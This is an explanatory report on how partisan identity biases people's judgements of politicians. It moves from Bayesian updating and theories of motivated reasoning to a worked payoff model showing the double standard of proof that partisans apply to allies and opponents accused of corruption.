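# How partisan identity distorts beliefs about politicians on each side, and how the distortion can be modelled

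## What does it mean to say that partisans misjudge politicians?

People who identify with a political party tend to think well of its politicians and badly of the other side's, often even when everyone has seen the same evidence. Ditto (2019) defines partisan bias as the tendency to judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political side than when it challenges it. This definition describes a pattern in people's judgments without specifying its cause. Saying that partisans *misjudge* politicians adds the claim that their loyalties distorted how they got from the evidence to their judgments. Social psychologists call the group a person identifies with the in-group, and the rival group they compare it with the out-group. In party politics, these are usually the person's own party and its main competitor.

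Suppose a newspaper reports that a politician took bribes from a construction firm. A reader who supports the politician's party thinks the story is probably a smear, while a reader who supports the rival party is almost certain it is true. At least one of them must be leaning the wrong way, but that doesn't mean either reasoned badly. Hebbar and Langbort (2022) model a similar situation mathematically in *On The Role of Social Identity in the Market for (Mis)information*, with a politician who is either corrupt or clean, a news agency that reports on the matter, and a reader who belongs to one of two political groups.

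### A reader with no stake in the answer

The usual standard is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A reader who has never heard of the politician might think guilt and innocence equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. That starting point is the reader's prior. How far the story should move the reader depends on how much more probable such a story is if the politician took bribes than if the politician did not. Say the newspaper would run it about 60 of every 100 politicians who had taken bribes, and also about 20 of every 100 who had not, because of forged documents or sources with a grudge. Dividing 60 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

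posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the reader's posterior, the probability after reading, is 75%. A second report of equal strength from an independent source would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the newspaper printed bribery stories about honest and dishonest politicians equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the story should not change anyone's belief.

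A reader who follows this rule perfectly can still be wrong, because a quarter of the politicians they correctly give a 75% chance of guilt are innocent. A biased reader may also reach the right answer by luck. Misjudgement here therefore means handling evidence badly rather than holding a false belief.

### Priors, trust and wishes

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists three reasons two people might disagree: they started with different beliefs, they get their news from different sources, or they distort their inferences differently. Any of the three could explain why readers of the bribery story disagree.

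The supporter and the opponent may start with different beliefs. The supporter has followed the politician for years, has seen nothing suspicious, and puts the chance of corruption at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The opponent has no firm view and starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Both accept that the story has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of guilt. The supporter's odds rise to 3 to 19, about 14%, and the opponent's to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have updated correctly on the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61.

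Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, makes the same point with a hypothetical experiment on climate change. Everyone in it agrees that a new study deserves a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of human-caused warming. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% confidence that humans are causing warming, while Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3%. A pollster who counted only how many people in each party accept the claim would see a Democrat change her mind but no Republican do so, and might easily call that bias. Kahan adds two Republicans who had come across the study before the experiment began. They rightly do not change their beliefs, because their priors already include it. Likewise, a supporter who took account of the bribery allegation when they heard it on the radio should not change their belief again when they read it in print.

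A reader's trust in a source affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose now that both readers start at odds of 1 to 1, but the supporter thinks the newspaper has a vendetta against the party and would print a bribery story about 50 of every 100 honest politicians in it and 60 of every 100 dishonest ones. The supporter's likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so the supporter ends at about 55%, while the opponent, who thinks the paper is careful, ends at 75%. As Kahan points out, Bayes' theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. The supporter may distrust the newspaper for good or bad reasons, but if the distrust is sincere and based on the paper's record, the small change in belief is the correct response to it. In Thaler's American example, Democrats and Republicans may differ in how informative they find the kinds of arguments they would hear on MSNBC, a liberal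 television channel, and Fox News, a conservative one.

The remaining reason the two readers might disagree is that they want different things to be true. Suppose they share a prior of 1 to 1 and the same opinion of the newspaper, so that both would put the chance of guilt at 75% if the story were about a politician in a country they had never visited. But the politician is from their own country. The supporter, who would hate the story to be true, finds reasons to set it aside and stays at 50%. The opponent, who would be delighted, treats the one report as two independent ones and ends at 90%. Neither number follows from what the readers believe about politicians and newspapers. If the politician had belonged to the other party and nothing else had changed, the two readers would have swapped verdicts.

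Only this last case is motivated reasoning, in which people's beliefs are influenced by what they want the answer to be. Real readers often differ in their priors, trust and wishes all at once, and rational and motivated learning frequently look alike in data, as Little and Nunnari (2025) stress in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. The two are still conceptually distinct, because people who cared only about the truth could differ in their priors and trust.

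### What people want from a belief

The standard account of these wishes comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who reviewed several decades of experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) and sorted people's motives for reasoning into two kinds. An accuracy motive is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, while a directional motive is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda counts reasoning under either motive as motivated reasoning, but the term now usually implies a directional motive, and this report uses it that way from here on.

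A person can have both motives at once. Kunda describes a 1976 experiment in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their future date and remembered more about them. They also liked that person more and described their personality more favorably. Kunda thinks they paid attention because they wanted to know what the person was really like, and judged generously because they wanted the person to be nice. A partisan reading about a politician could well have both motives too. Supporters have some interest in knowing whether the politician is a crook, but they strongly prefer that the answer be no, so they can read carefully and still be biased.

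An accuracy motive does not guarantee accuracy, either. In Kunda's review, people generally reasoned more carefully and made fewer errors when they learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to defend their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect. Someone who sincerely trusts a bad method will, if anything, apply it more diligently when accuracy matters more.

Directional motives do not let people believe whatever they please. Kunda argues that someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draws the conclusion only if the justification holds up. The bias enters while the person is building the justification, because they search memory for facts and rules that favour the desired answer and do not notice that the search is one-sided. The supporter of the accused politician remembers that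 the newspaper had to retract a story two years ago and that the source once worked for a rival. Each of these facts may be true and even relevant. But if the accused had belonged to the other party, the supporter would have easily recalled the newspaper's prizes for investigative reporting.

An experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman shows both the bias and its limit. Participants read about a study of how caffeine affects a serious disease. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine made the disease worse found the study less convincing than light drinkers did, listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound. But they still recognised that the strong parts of the study were stronger than the weak parts. Kunda concedes that the results of studies like this one could have another explanation, because heavy and light coffee drinkers may have held different beliefs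 about caffeine beforehand. The few researchers who tried to rule out such differences got similar results.

If Kunda is right about the limit, evidence should weaken a partisan's belief and, if there is enough of it, overturn it. A supporter can explain away one newspaper story, but a signed confession with bank records attached leaves very little basis for justifying disbelief, and most supporters would have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

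### Why a stranger's guilt matters to the reader

In most of Kunda's examples, the person has an obvious stake, such as their health, their prospects at university, or an evening with someone they hope to like. The reader of the bribery story will probably never meet the politician. Some readers may have a practical interest because their party could win the seat, but many people care intensely about scandals even when they have nothing to gain from them.

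Social identity theory offers a reason. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set it out at the University of Bristol. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, start from the assumption that people want to think well of themselves, and add that part of a person's self-image comes from the groups to which that person belongs. They call this part social identity. Later writers, Hebbar and Langbort among them, summarise the theory as a sequence of three processes:

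- **Categorisation.** People divide society into kinds of people, such as men and women, or supporters of party A and supporters of party B.
- **Identification.** They place themselves in some of these categories and take on the norms that go with them. The supporter comes to think "I am an A person", and the party's reputation becomes partly the supporter's own.
- **Comparison.** They measure their group against other groups, and their own standing rises or falls with the result.

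Comparison is the step that matters most for beliefs about politicians, because it makes status relative. A group has high prestige when it compares well with some other group. Suppose a supporter gives both parties 6 out of 10 for honesty. The supporter's own party would take a two-point lead if it rose to 8 or if the rival party fell to 4. So bad news about the out-group can raise a person's own standing even when nothing about the in-group has improved. Hebbar and Langbort apply this to belief by arguing that a partisan loses something by concluding either that an in-group politician is corrupt or that an out-group politician is clean. Simple fondness for one's own party would explain only the first loss, and the opponent's pleasure in the bribery story is hard to understand without the second.

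Tajfel and Turner had experimental evidence for stressing relative position. In the studies they cite, experimenters sorted people into groups on trivial grounds and had them divide money among anonymous members of both groups. The participants gave up larger gains for their own group to secure smaller gains that put it ahead. But they had no evidence to weigh, so the hypothesis that the same urge also affects what people believe about bribery needs separate tests.

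Tajfel and Turner also set three conditions for the theory to apply. People must feel they are members of the group, the difference in question must carry some value in their society, and they must see the other group as a relevant comparison. Honesty in office meets the second condition almost everywhere. A voter who registered with a party years ago and has hardly thought about it since may not meet the first, and a scandal in a foreign parliament will usually not meet the third. According to the theory, the bribery story should divide committed partisans of competing parties and leave most other readers close to 75%.

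### Wanting something to be true and already believing it

This bias differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to information that fits what one already believes. A reader with confirmation bias who feels sure that the politician is honest might conclude from the bribery story that the newspaper must be careless, and so give the story no weight. The reader's prior then determines the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds, when it should determine only the starting odds. A reader who always reasons this way will never correct a mistaken belief, even when given good evidence against it.

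Most partisans expect the best of their own politicians and also want the best to be true, so confirmation bias and directional motives push them the same way. The two would push in opposite directions for a disillusioned supporter who has unhappily suspected for years that the politician takes bribes. Confirmation bias would lead this person to accept the bribery story too quickly because it fits their suspicion, while a directional motive would lead them to resist it because it is painful. Hebbar and Langbort draw the distinction similarly, saying that confirmation bias depends only on how close the news is to the reader's prior, not on whether it flatters or embarrasses the reader's group.

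Kahan argues that much of what looks like confirmation bias in politics is politically motivated reasoning. A person's political identity shapes both their earlier beliefs and how they weigh new evidence, so the two match because they have a common cause. Researchers can test this by changing what a conclusion would mean for someone's group without changing the person's earlier beliefs. In a study of climate change by Kahan and colleagues, people with strong pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might make limits on industry unnecessary. The reading made the conclusion easier for them to accept but gave them no evidence about whether the planet was warming, so confirmation bias doesn't predict the shift.

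A more direct test used the American presidential election of 2016. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win. They recruited people so that about half would give two different names, and most of this half wanted Donald Trump but expected Hillary Clinton. Everyone then read a short report on the polls that pointed to one winner or the other, picked at random, and gave a second forecast on a hundred-point slider. People moved further towards the report when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whatever they had expected beforehand. They moved less when it matched their expectations, at least partly because many had started close to certain and had little room to become surer. Among the 370 people who had started with moderate confidence or less, the effect of expectations almost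 disappeared, while the effect of desire remained. The median shift in this group was about 3 points when the report favoured the candidate they wanted and 0.7 when it favoured the other.

So people's wishes can affect their beliefs about a matter of fact separately from their expectations, though in this experiment the effect was not large. Tappin and colleagues asked for a forecast, not a judgment of anyone's conduct, and people may want a candidate to win because of taxes or judges, without thinking about their group's standing.

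## What could anyone gain from a false belief about a politician?

People whose wishes shape their beliefs must get something from those beliefs that the truth would not give them. Models of partisan judgement call this the identity payoff, which is the gain or loss from believing something good or bad about a member of one's own group or the rival group. Tajfel and Turner traced it to self-esteem. Later researchers have added the approval of friends and the need to argue the party's case. These explanations differ on whether a partisan who reads the news alone, with nobody to impress, would be biased at all.

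### Pride in the party

Van Bavel and Pereira (2018), in *The Partisan Brain*, start from social identity theory but lengthen the list of things people get from a party. Members find company at rallies, gain status when the party wins, and take guidance from it about what is right. Any of these can give a person a reason to agree with the party even when the party is wrong. Van Bavel and Pereira suppose that people give each possible belief a value and then choose between them. When the party's line is false, the value of the accurate belief is roughly:

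V = w₁ × accuracy − (w₂ × belonging + w₃ × status + …)

Each w is the weight a person gives to a goal in a given setting, and the dots stand for further goals such as certainty and moral approval. Suppose the politician in the bribery story did take the money, and a supporter's weighted goals come to 5 points for accuracy, 2 for belonging and 4 for status. V is then 5 − (2 + 4) = −1, and the supporter sides with the party. If the supporter joins a choir and no longer needs the party for company, the belonging term falls to 0, V rises to 1, and the supporter accepts that the politician is guilty. Van Bavel and Pereira recommend meeting people's social needs outside politics to reduce the bias.

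The same goals lead people to the truth when their party happens to be right. They can also directly encourage accuracy in groups that value it. Van Bavel and Pereira give scientists, jurors and investigative journalists as examples.

Van Bavel and Pereira's main example is the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. In a survey that month, Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's supporters or non-voters to mistake a photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 crowd for Trump's. According to their model, a Republican gained status from believing that Trump's crowd was bigger than a Democratic president's, and a sense of belonging from agreeing with the White House press secretary, who had called it the largest ever. Van Bavel and Pereira acknowledge that some of these people may have known the right answer and refused to give it.

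The formula is more useful for listing motives than for predicting beliefs. It has no term for the strength of the evidence, and it can fit almost any result unless someone measures the weights beforehand. In *Updating the identity-based model of belief*, Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues (2024) revise the model to include the information available to people. They argue that partisanship also affects whether people look for more evidence, where they look and which sources they trust. This makes the model more realistic but harder to distinguish from the rival view that partisans simply trust different newspapers.

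### Staying on good terms with friends

In Kahan's account, more of the benefit of a false belief comes from other people. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues compare how two kinds of mistake affect an ordinary citizen. Being wrong about climate change does the citizen no harm, because one person's shopping, voting and talking are too small to change the climate or the policy. Disagreeing with friends about climate change may lose the citizen their friends' trust, their reputation in the community and even work. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their friends believe, although everyone is worse off when a whole society does so.

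The bribery story can have the same structure. A local party member who wrongly defends the accused politician will probably never suffer for it, while one who calls the politician a crook at a branch meeting may face lasting hostility from other members.

Kahan and colleagues think such pressure is rare, because very few facts become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. When a fact does become a sign of loyalty, anyone can work out what their friends think about it without understanding the evidence. People who are good at understanding evidence can also use that skill to find support for the group's view that others would miss.

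To test this, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Participants had to compare proportions to read it correctly, because the two usual shortcuts gave the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among people who were good with numbers.

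This fits Kahan's account, but it may have causes other than fear of losing friends. The philosopher Daniel Williams points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) that people find it hard to assess any argument whose conclusion they disbelieve, even when it has nothing to do with politics, such as an argument that mice are insects. Strong opinions about guns could interfere with people's arithmetic in the same way.

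### Why the mistakes are cheap

Kahan's comparison depends on political errors doing almost no harm to the individual who makes them. The usual explanation is that one vote hardly ever decides an election. Suppose having an honest representative instead of a dishonest one would be worth $1,000 to a reader, whose vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. If a false belief leads the reader to vote for the dishonest candidate, the expected loss is one cent. The loss from the false belief is often smaller, since many partisans would vote for their party even without it.

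The expected loss is larger for someone who cares about other people. If 100,000 residents would each gain $1,000, and the reader cared about each of them as much as about themselves, the expected loss would be about $1,000. Few voters are that generous, but many care somewhat about the public good, so the one-cent figure understates their reasons to form an accurate belief.

Economists had long used the one-cent argument to explain why voters know so little about politics, which they call rational ignorance. Learning takes time and changes nothing, so people don't bother. But ignorance alone should leave people unsure of themselves, while partisans are often certain and wrong in a predictable direction. *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (Caplan, 2001) explains the difference by treating irrationality as a good that people consume. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold, and their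 price is whatever the holder loses by being wrong. Caplan says on the History News Network that people demand less irrationality as its price rises, just as they buy fewer pears. Voters get politically comforting beliefs "at a bargain price", a phrase of Caplan's quoted in Cato Unbound's *Caplan's Republic* (2006). Other people bear the rest of the loss, because they have to live under the government that the voters choose.

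The voters in Caplan's theory believe what they say. Course notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024) contrast them with voters in a rival theory, who know their votes change nothing and use them only to express their values.

Paulson (2024) argues in *The very idea of rational irrationality* that people cannot choose a belief just because being wrong would do them little harm, since believing that a policy is best already commits a person to it. Someone who openly reasoned that a belief was harmful but pleasant could not go on holding it. Caplan describes a less deliberate process, in which people check a belief carefully when mistakes hurt them and stop checking when they don't, without ever calculating the benefits and harms. Paulson may be right that such people are not fully rational, but they would still be biased. They also don't need to know how little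 their vote counts. Misjudging a politician has no direct consequences for a reader, so nothing prompts the reader to look again.

Beliefs also guide choices outside the polling booth, where people do bear the consequences of being wrong. A builder who supports the accused politician's party may have to decide whether to bid for a contract from the politician's office. If the politician gives contracts to whoever pays a bribe, an honest bid wastes weeks of work. Caplan's theory predicts that the builder will see the politician more clearly than a fellow supporter with nothing at stake. But high stakes may not remove the bias completely. Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, argues that people indulge irrational beliefs even at some loss to themselves. His examples are parents who do not vaccinate their children and shoppers who pay extra for local or fair-trade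 goods. The shoppers are a weak example, since a person can pay more for coffee to help farmers without believing anything false. The parents are a better one, because the risk falls on their own child.

The objection has limited force for beliefs about politicians, since most people who read about a bribe will never do business with the person accused. It matters more for beliefs about vaccines or the economy, which affect people's decisions about their own health and savings.

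### Arguing the party's case

People can hold false beliefs about politicians because being wrong does them little harm, but this doesn't explain which false beliefs they will want. Williams argues that partisans want beliefs that help their side win arguments. A political party is a coalition, and people who join one take on its interests as partly their own. Without noticing, they then start to reason like press secretaries, looking for whatever makes their party seem to deserve power more than its rivals.

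Williams supports this with experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to argue for one side of a question. Their beliefs soon moved towards the side they had to defend, though they had no earlier stake in it. Because the assignment was random, differences in prior beliefs cannot explain the shift. Most of these people were not defending a party, however, so the experiments show that advocacy can bias belief, but not how much of partisans' bias it explains.

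Williams finds the self-esteem account inadequate for two reasons. First, it does not explain why humans evolved to find group pride so rewarding, since a pleasant feeling does not by itself help anyone survive. Second, it has trouble explaining beliefs that make partisans miserable. Many are convinced that the other party is about to ruin the country, which frightens them but also gives them a strong reason to vote against it. The second argument is not decisive, because people can fear the other party and still enjoy belonging to the side they consider decent.

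The press secretary comparison also explains the limits that Kunda noticed. A spokesperson who denies what everyone can see soon loses credibility, so a good one concedes the fact and argues about what it means. Williams cites a study of the Iraq war in which Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties and that no weapons of mass destruction had been found. They still disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found the weapons. In other research, partisans who had to admit that their leader had behaved badly remembered something worse that the other leader had done. If the accused politician confesses, Williams would expect supporters to acknowledge the bribe and start talking about the rival party's bribes.

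### Alone, in company, and about the other side

Suppose the supporter reads the bribery story at home and never talks politics with anyone. If the benefit of a false belief is pride, the bias should be as strong as ever, because pride depends on what the supporter privately believes. If the benefit is only other people's approval, the supporter has no reason to be biased, since friends can punish only what they hear. Even a supporter who does talk politics could defend the politician at the branch meeting and privately think the worst.

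Kahan and colleagues hold a less strict version of the social account. They describe people's stake in their group as psychological as well as material, and the bias as a defence that steers people away from beliefs that could lose them their friends. Someone who sees friends from their party every week may find it easier to believe in the politician than to keep pretending, and will probably keep the belief in private. Even so, the bias should be weaker in people whose friends disagree about politics or don't care about it. If the bias serves advocacy, it would also appear in private, because people who expect to argue convince themselves beforehand, but it should fade in someone who has given up arguing.

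Only a deliberate show of loyalty strictly needs an audience, and it can lead people to give insincere survey answers without changing their beliefs. Williams treats the wish to signal loyalty as a separate motive from advocacy, and suggests that it may explain why partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side. A competent advocate would want to know what opponents were about to say. Paying people for correct answers does not easily separate sincere bias from display. Kahan, quoted in Econlib (2016), objects that money gives people a reason for accuracy that they lack in ordinary political life, so their paid answers are the artificial ones.

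The accounts also differ in what they predict about attitudes to rival politicians. Pride depends on comparison, so it should lead people to disparage rival politicians as well as excuse their own. Advocacy should have the same effect wherever two parties compete for the same office, because a scandal in one party helps the other. The wish for friends' approval leads people to scorn rival politicians only if their friends do. That scorn should fade if the two parties form a coalition government and the friends warm to their new partners.

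*Identity concerns drive belief* (Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,420 Americans. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to believe news that their own side had upheld its values, or that the other side had undermined them. Pride and advocacy would both produce this pattern, but so would approval in a country where most partisans' friends dislike the other party.

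An experiment in *Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* suggests that a need for company can turn people against outsiders even without such a history. The experimenters put people into arbitrary groups and made some of them feel socially excluded. The excluded participants became less ready to believe statements that out-group members endorsed, with no matching change for statements that in-group members endorsed. However, the experiment measured belief in statements, and people might distrust what a stranger says without thinking the stranger corrupt.

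A more revealing test would be how supporters react when a party disowns one of its own politicians. If they believe things to win their friends' approval or to advocate for the party, they should change their minds quickly, because their friends and the party now want the politician gone. If they believe things out of pride, they should be more reluctant, at least until they can tell themselves that the politician was never really one of them. A scandal about an obscure councillor would also separate the accounts, before the party has said anything. If pride or advocacy is the motive, readers should divide along party lines from the first headline. Kahan's account, in which the motive is approval, predicts a fairer hearing at first, unless the councillor's party label is enough to tell readers what their friends will think.

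## How does a reward for belief change the verdict on an accused politician?

Pride, friendship and advocacy give people different reasons to hold a false belief, but a model can represent any of them as a number and set it against the wish to be right. Hebbar and Langbort do this for a reader who has to judge a politician either corrupt or clean. The reader's payoff has three parts:

- The reader earns λ_a, the accuracy weight, for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one.
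- The reader loses λ_s × Δ_I for judging an in-group politician corrupt. The identity weight λ_s measures how much the reader cares about the group's standing, and Δ_I is the in-group cost.
- The reader loses λ_s × Δ_O for judging an out-group politician clean, where Δ_O is the out-group cost.

The identity losses depend on the verdict, so a supporter who concludes that an ally took bribes suffers the loss whether or not the ally did. Hebbar and Langbort mention the benefit that everyone gets from having an honest politician in office, but they leave it out of the calculation because a reader's opinion can't make a politician honest. For the same reason, they leave out any harm a party suffers from actually having a corrupt politician in its ranks.

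The formula expresses the identity payoff entirely as losses, but a reader who loses 2 points by clearing an opponent reaches the same verdicts as one who gains 2 points by condemning the opponent. It therefore covers pleasure at a rival's disgrace as well as discomfort at a rival's good reputation.

### Two standards of proof

In Hebbar and Langbort's paper, the reader sees only a news agency's message, roughly "corrupt" or "not corrupt", and not the politician's party. People reading about real scandals nearly always know the party. The derivation below is not in the paper. It starts from the published payoff and assumes that the reader also knows the politician's party.

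Suppose the reader has weighed all the evidence by Bayes' rule and puts the probability of guilt at p. For an in-group politician, the two verdicts have these expected payoffs:

judging corrupt: λ_a × p − λ_s × Δ_I

judging clean: λ_a × (1 − p)

The first is at least as large as the second when 2 × λ_a × p is at least λ_a + λ_s × Δ_I. Dividing both sides by 2 × λ_a gives the standard of proof for an ally's guilt:

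p ≥ ½(1 + λ_sΔ_I/λ_a)

For an out-group politician the identity loss falls on the other verdict. Judging corrupt is now worth λ_a × p, and judging clean is worth λ_a × (1 − p) − λ_s × Δ_O. The reader clears an opponent only if the probability of innocence is high enough:

1 − p ≥ ½(1 + λ_sΔ_O/λ_a)

A reader with no identity weight uses a standard of one half in both cases and simply picks the likelier verdict.

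Suppose a reader has λ_a = 0.8 and λ_s = 0.2, and the costs are Δ_I = 1 and Δ_O = 2, as they are for one of Hebbar and Langbort's two groups. This reader condemns an ally once the probability of guilt reaches ½(1 + 0.25) = 0.625. The reader acquits an opponent only if the probability of innocence reaches ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75, and so condemns an opponent whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.25.

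If the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 40%, clearing the ally is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and condemning the ally is worth 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.12. For the opponent, clearing is worth 0.48 − 0.4 = 0.08 and condemning is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The reader therefore clears the ally and condemns the opponent on identical evidence, although each is probably innocent. The reader condemns the ally only when the odds of guilt exceed 5 to 3, but condemns the opponent once they exceed 1 to 3, so the evidence against the ally has to be five times as strong.

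Two readers with these weights who belong to rival parties would disagree about any politician whose probability of guilt lies between 25% and 62.5%, and agree about everyone else. Both would condemn the politician in the bribery story, which takes a reader from 50% to 75%. The width of the disputed range is λ_s(Δ_I + Δ_O)/(2λ_a) as long as both thresholds stay between 0 and 1, so doubling the accuracy weight halves the width.

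Identity should therefore matter most where the evidence leaves real doubt. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, with more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, in a survey experiment on how people tell true from false claims about politicised issues such as climate change and public health. A fixed identity weight would explain this if people end up less certain about complex topics. But people may also find it easier to invent excuses when a subject is complicated, so this model isn't the only possible explanation.

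The double standard depends on knowing the accused's party. A reader who thought the accused equally likely to belong to either side, whatever the evidence, would condemn at a 43.75% probability of guilt, midway between the two thresholds. This midpoint is below one half because Δ_O is larger than Δ_I. If the two were equal, the reader would be unbiased until they learned the party.

Hebbar and Langbort assume throughout that Δ_O is at least as large as Δ_I. Their evidence is indirect. One study they cite found that negative language about the out-group strongly drove engagement on Facebook and Twitter, and another found that negative news spreads faster. They concede that wanting to share a post may not directly reveal what a person gains from it. People can also share a story without believing it. The double standard does not depend on this assumption about Δ_O and Δ_I. With both costs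 set at 1, the thresholds for guilt would be 62.5% for an ally and 37.5% for an opponent.

A more serious restriction is that the reader has to pick a verdict. Suppose the reader could also withhold judgement, with no identity penalty, and earn half the accuracy reward, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. At a 40% probability of guilt, withholding judgement is worth 0.4. The reader still clears the ally, for 0.48, but no longer condemns the opponent, for 0.32. The reader now condemns opponents from 50% and allies from 75%, and clears an opponent only when certain of innocence. Failing to clear opponents who are probably innocent is a milder fault than condemning them.

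### When no evidence is enough

Hebbar and Langbort use heavier identity weights in their own worked example, with λ_a = 0.55 and λ_s = 0.45. With the same costs as before, the standard for judging an ally guilty rises to about 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. Two independent reports as strong as the bribery story take a reader from even odds to 9 to 1, just too low to condemn the ally. A third raises the odds to 27 to 1, and the reader condemns the ally.

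No report can lead the reader to clear the opponent, because the required probability of innocence is ½(1 + 0.9/0.55), or about 1.32, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even when the reader is certain that the opponent is innocent, clearing them is worth 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, while condemning them is worth 0.

| Accuracy weight and identity weight | Condemns an ally at | Condemns an opponent at |
|---|---|---|
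| 1 and 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 91% | any probability |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | never | any probability |

A reader can never accept that an opponent is innocent once λ_s × Δ_O exceeds λ_a, or that an ally is guilty once λ_s × Δ_I exceeds λ_a. If the weights add up to 1, with Δ_O = 2 and Δ_I = 1, these thresholds are identity weights of one third and one half. A reader whose identity weight falls between them can eventually accept an ally's guilt but never an opponent's innocence.

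This conflicts with Kunda's finding that people engaged in motivated reasoning still need to justify their conclusions, since a conclusive alibi leaves a hostile reader with little to justify a guilty verdict. The payoff has no such limit because a reader loses at most λ_a by being wrong, however obvious the error. If the loss grew without bound as evidence accumulated, enough evidence would outweigh any finite identity cost. The conflict may be smaller in practice, since an opponent with an alibi for one bribe may have taken others, and partisans seldom see proof that a rival is honest in general.

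### Is a verdict a belief?

In all these examples the reader's probabilities remain Bayesian. A reader who gives both politicians a 40% chance of guilt would accept the same bets on each, and only the yes-or-no verdict differs. A critic can therefore object that the model explains bias in people's verdicts but not in their opinions. This payoff cannot produce the shifts in forecasts that Tappin and colleagues found in their election experiment. Explaining those shifts requires a model that distorts the probabilities themselves.

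Otherwise, how much the objection matters depends on what a belief is. According to the Lockean thesis, a person must believe a claim exactly when they are sufficiently confident of it. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst derives the thesis by treating belief as a bet. A true belief scores T, a false one scores F, which is negative, and suspending judgement scores 0. The bet is worth taking when the claim's probability is above −F/(T − F), which is two thirds if T = 1 and F = −2.

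Dorst argues that these values, and so the threshold, change with the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of 1,000 lottery tickets and 520 other people hold one each. Asked who they think will win, people can naturally answer "Steve", although his chance is only 48%. If one rival holds the other 520 tickets, the natural answer is the rival. People can thus believe something they consider less likely than not, and a partisan who condemns an opponent while thinking guilt only 40% likely might count as believing the opponent is guilty.

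The partisan's thresholds have the same form as Dorst's. Compared with clearing an ally, condemning gains λ_a − λ_sΔ_I if the ally is guilty and loses λ_a + λ_sΔ_I if the ally is innocent. Setting T to this gain and F to minus this loss gives exactly the in-group standard of proof. But Dorst requires T to be positive, so that a true belief is always better than none, and this keeps the threshold below 1. The reader with an identity weight of 0.45 is not maximising accuracy and violates this requirement, because correctly clearing an opponent is worth less to this reader than wrongly condemning one.

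Dorst also points out that it makes no sense to say that the dog is probably outside but that you don't think she is. Similarly, when the probability of an ally's guilt is 60%, the reader with an identity weight of 0.2 would have to say that the ally is probably corrupt but that they think the ally is clean. Hardly anyone talks like this about politicians, which suggests that either the verdict is not a belief or the reader is unaware of the 60% probability.

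Rigoli (2021), in *Masters of suspicion*, takes the second view. In this related model, a person combines prior beliefs with evidence to estimate how likely each hypothesis is, works out the expected reward of accepting each one, and accepts the one with the highest reward. Rigoli proposes that this process is subconscious and that the person experiences the accepted hypothesis as true. A supporter who cleared a probably guilty ally would then be sincere, and the verdict would be a belief in the everyday sense. This answers the objection only if the proposal is right, which Rigoli assumes but does not test. The paper shows that the model can accommodate earlier findings, such as people's tendency to hold political beliefs that suit their interests.

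In Rigoli's model, the reward for accepting a hypothesis also depends on whether it is true, so people can come to believe things they would hate to be true. In one example, a conservative hopes that immigration leaves tradition intact but concludes that immigration is destroying it, because overlooking a real threat would be worse than fearing a false one. Someone living under a mayor from the rival party might likewise hope the mayor is honest but conclude otherwise on weak evidence, because trusting a corrupt mayor is worse than suspecting an honest one. Caution could then explain part of the harsher standard people apply to opponents, even without group pride.

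Other philosophers separate belief from probability altogether. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues that a person can rationally be certain of something without believing it, so belief cannot just be a probability above some threshold. On this kind of view, the reader's probability could stay at 40% whichever way the belief went, but we would still need an argument that the partisan's verdict is that belief. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, calls it widely accepted that rational belief aims at truth. A verdict tilted by loyalty would fall short of that aim and so be irrational, but it could still be a belief.

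Whether readers keep earlier evidence after reaching a verdict matters when a second scandal breaks. The reader with an identity weight of 0.45 condemned the ally at the third report because the probabilities from the first two carried over. If the verdict "clean" instead erased the earlier evidence, the reader would return to even odds after every story. Each new report would raise the probability of guilt only to 75%, and the reader would clear the ally however many reports appeared. Hebbar and Langbort's reader judges one politician once, so their model doesn't show which happens. An experimenter could find out by asking partisans for a verdict and a probability after each of several reports.

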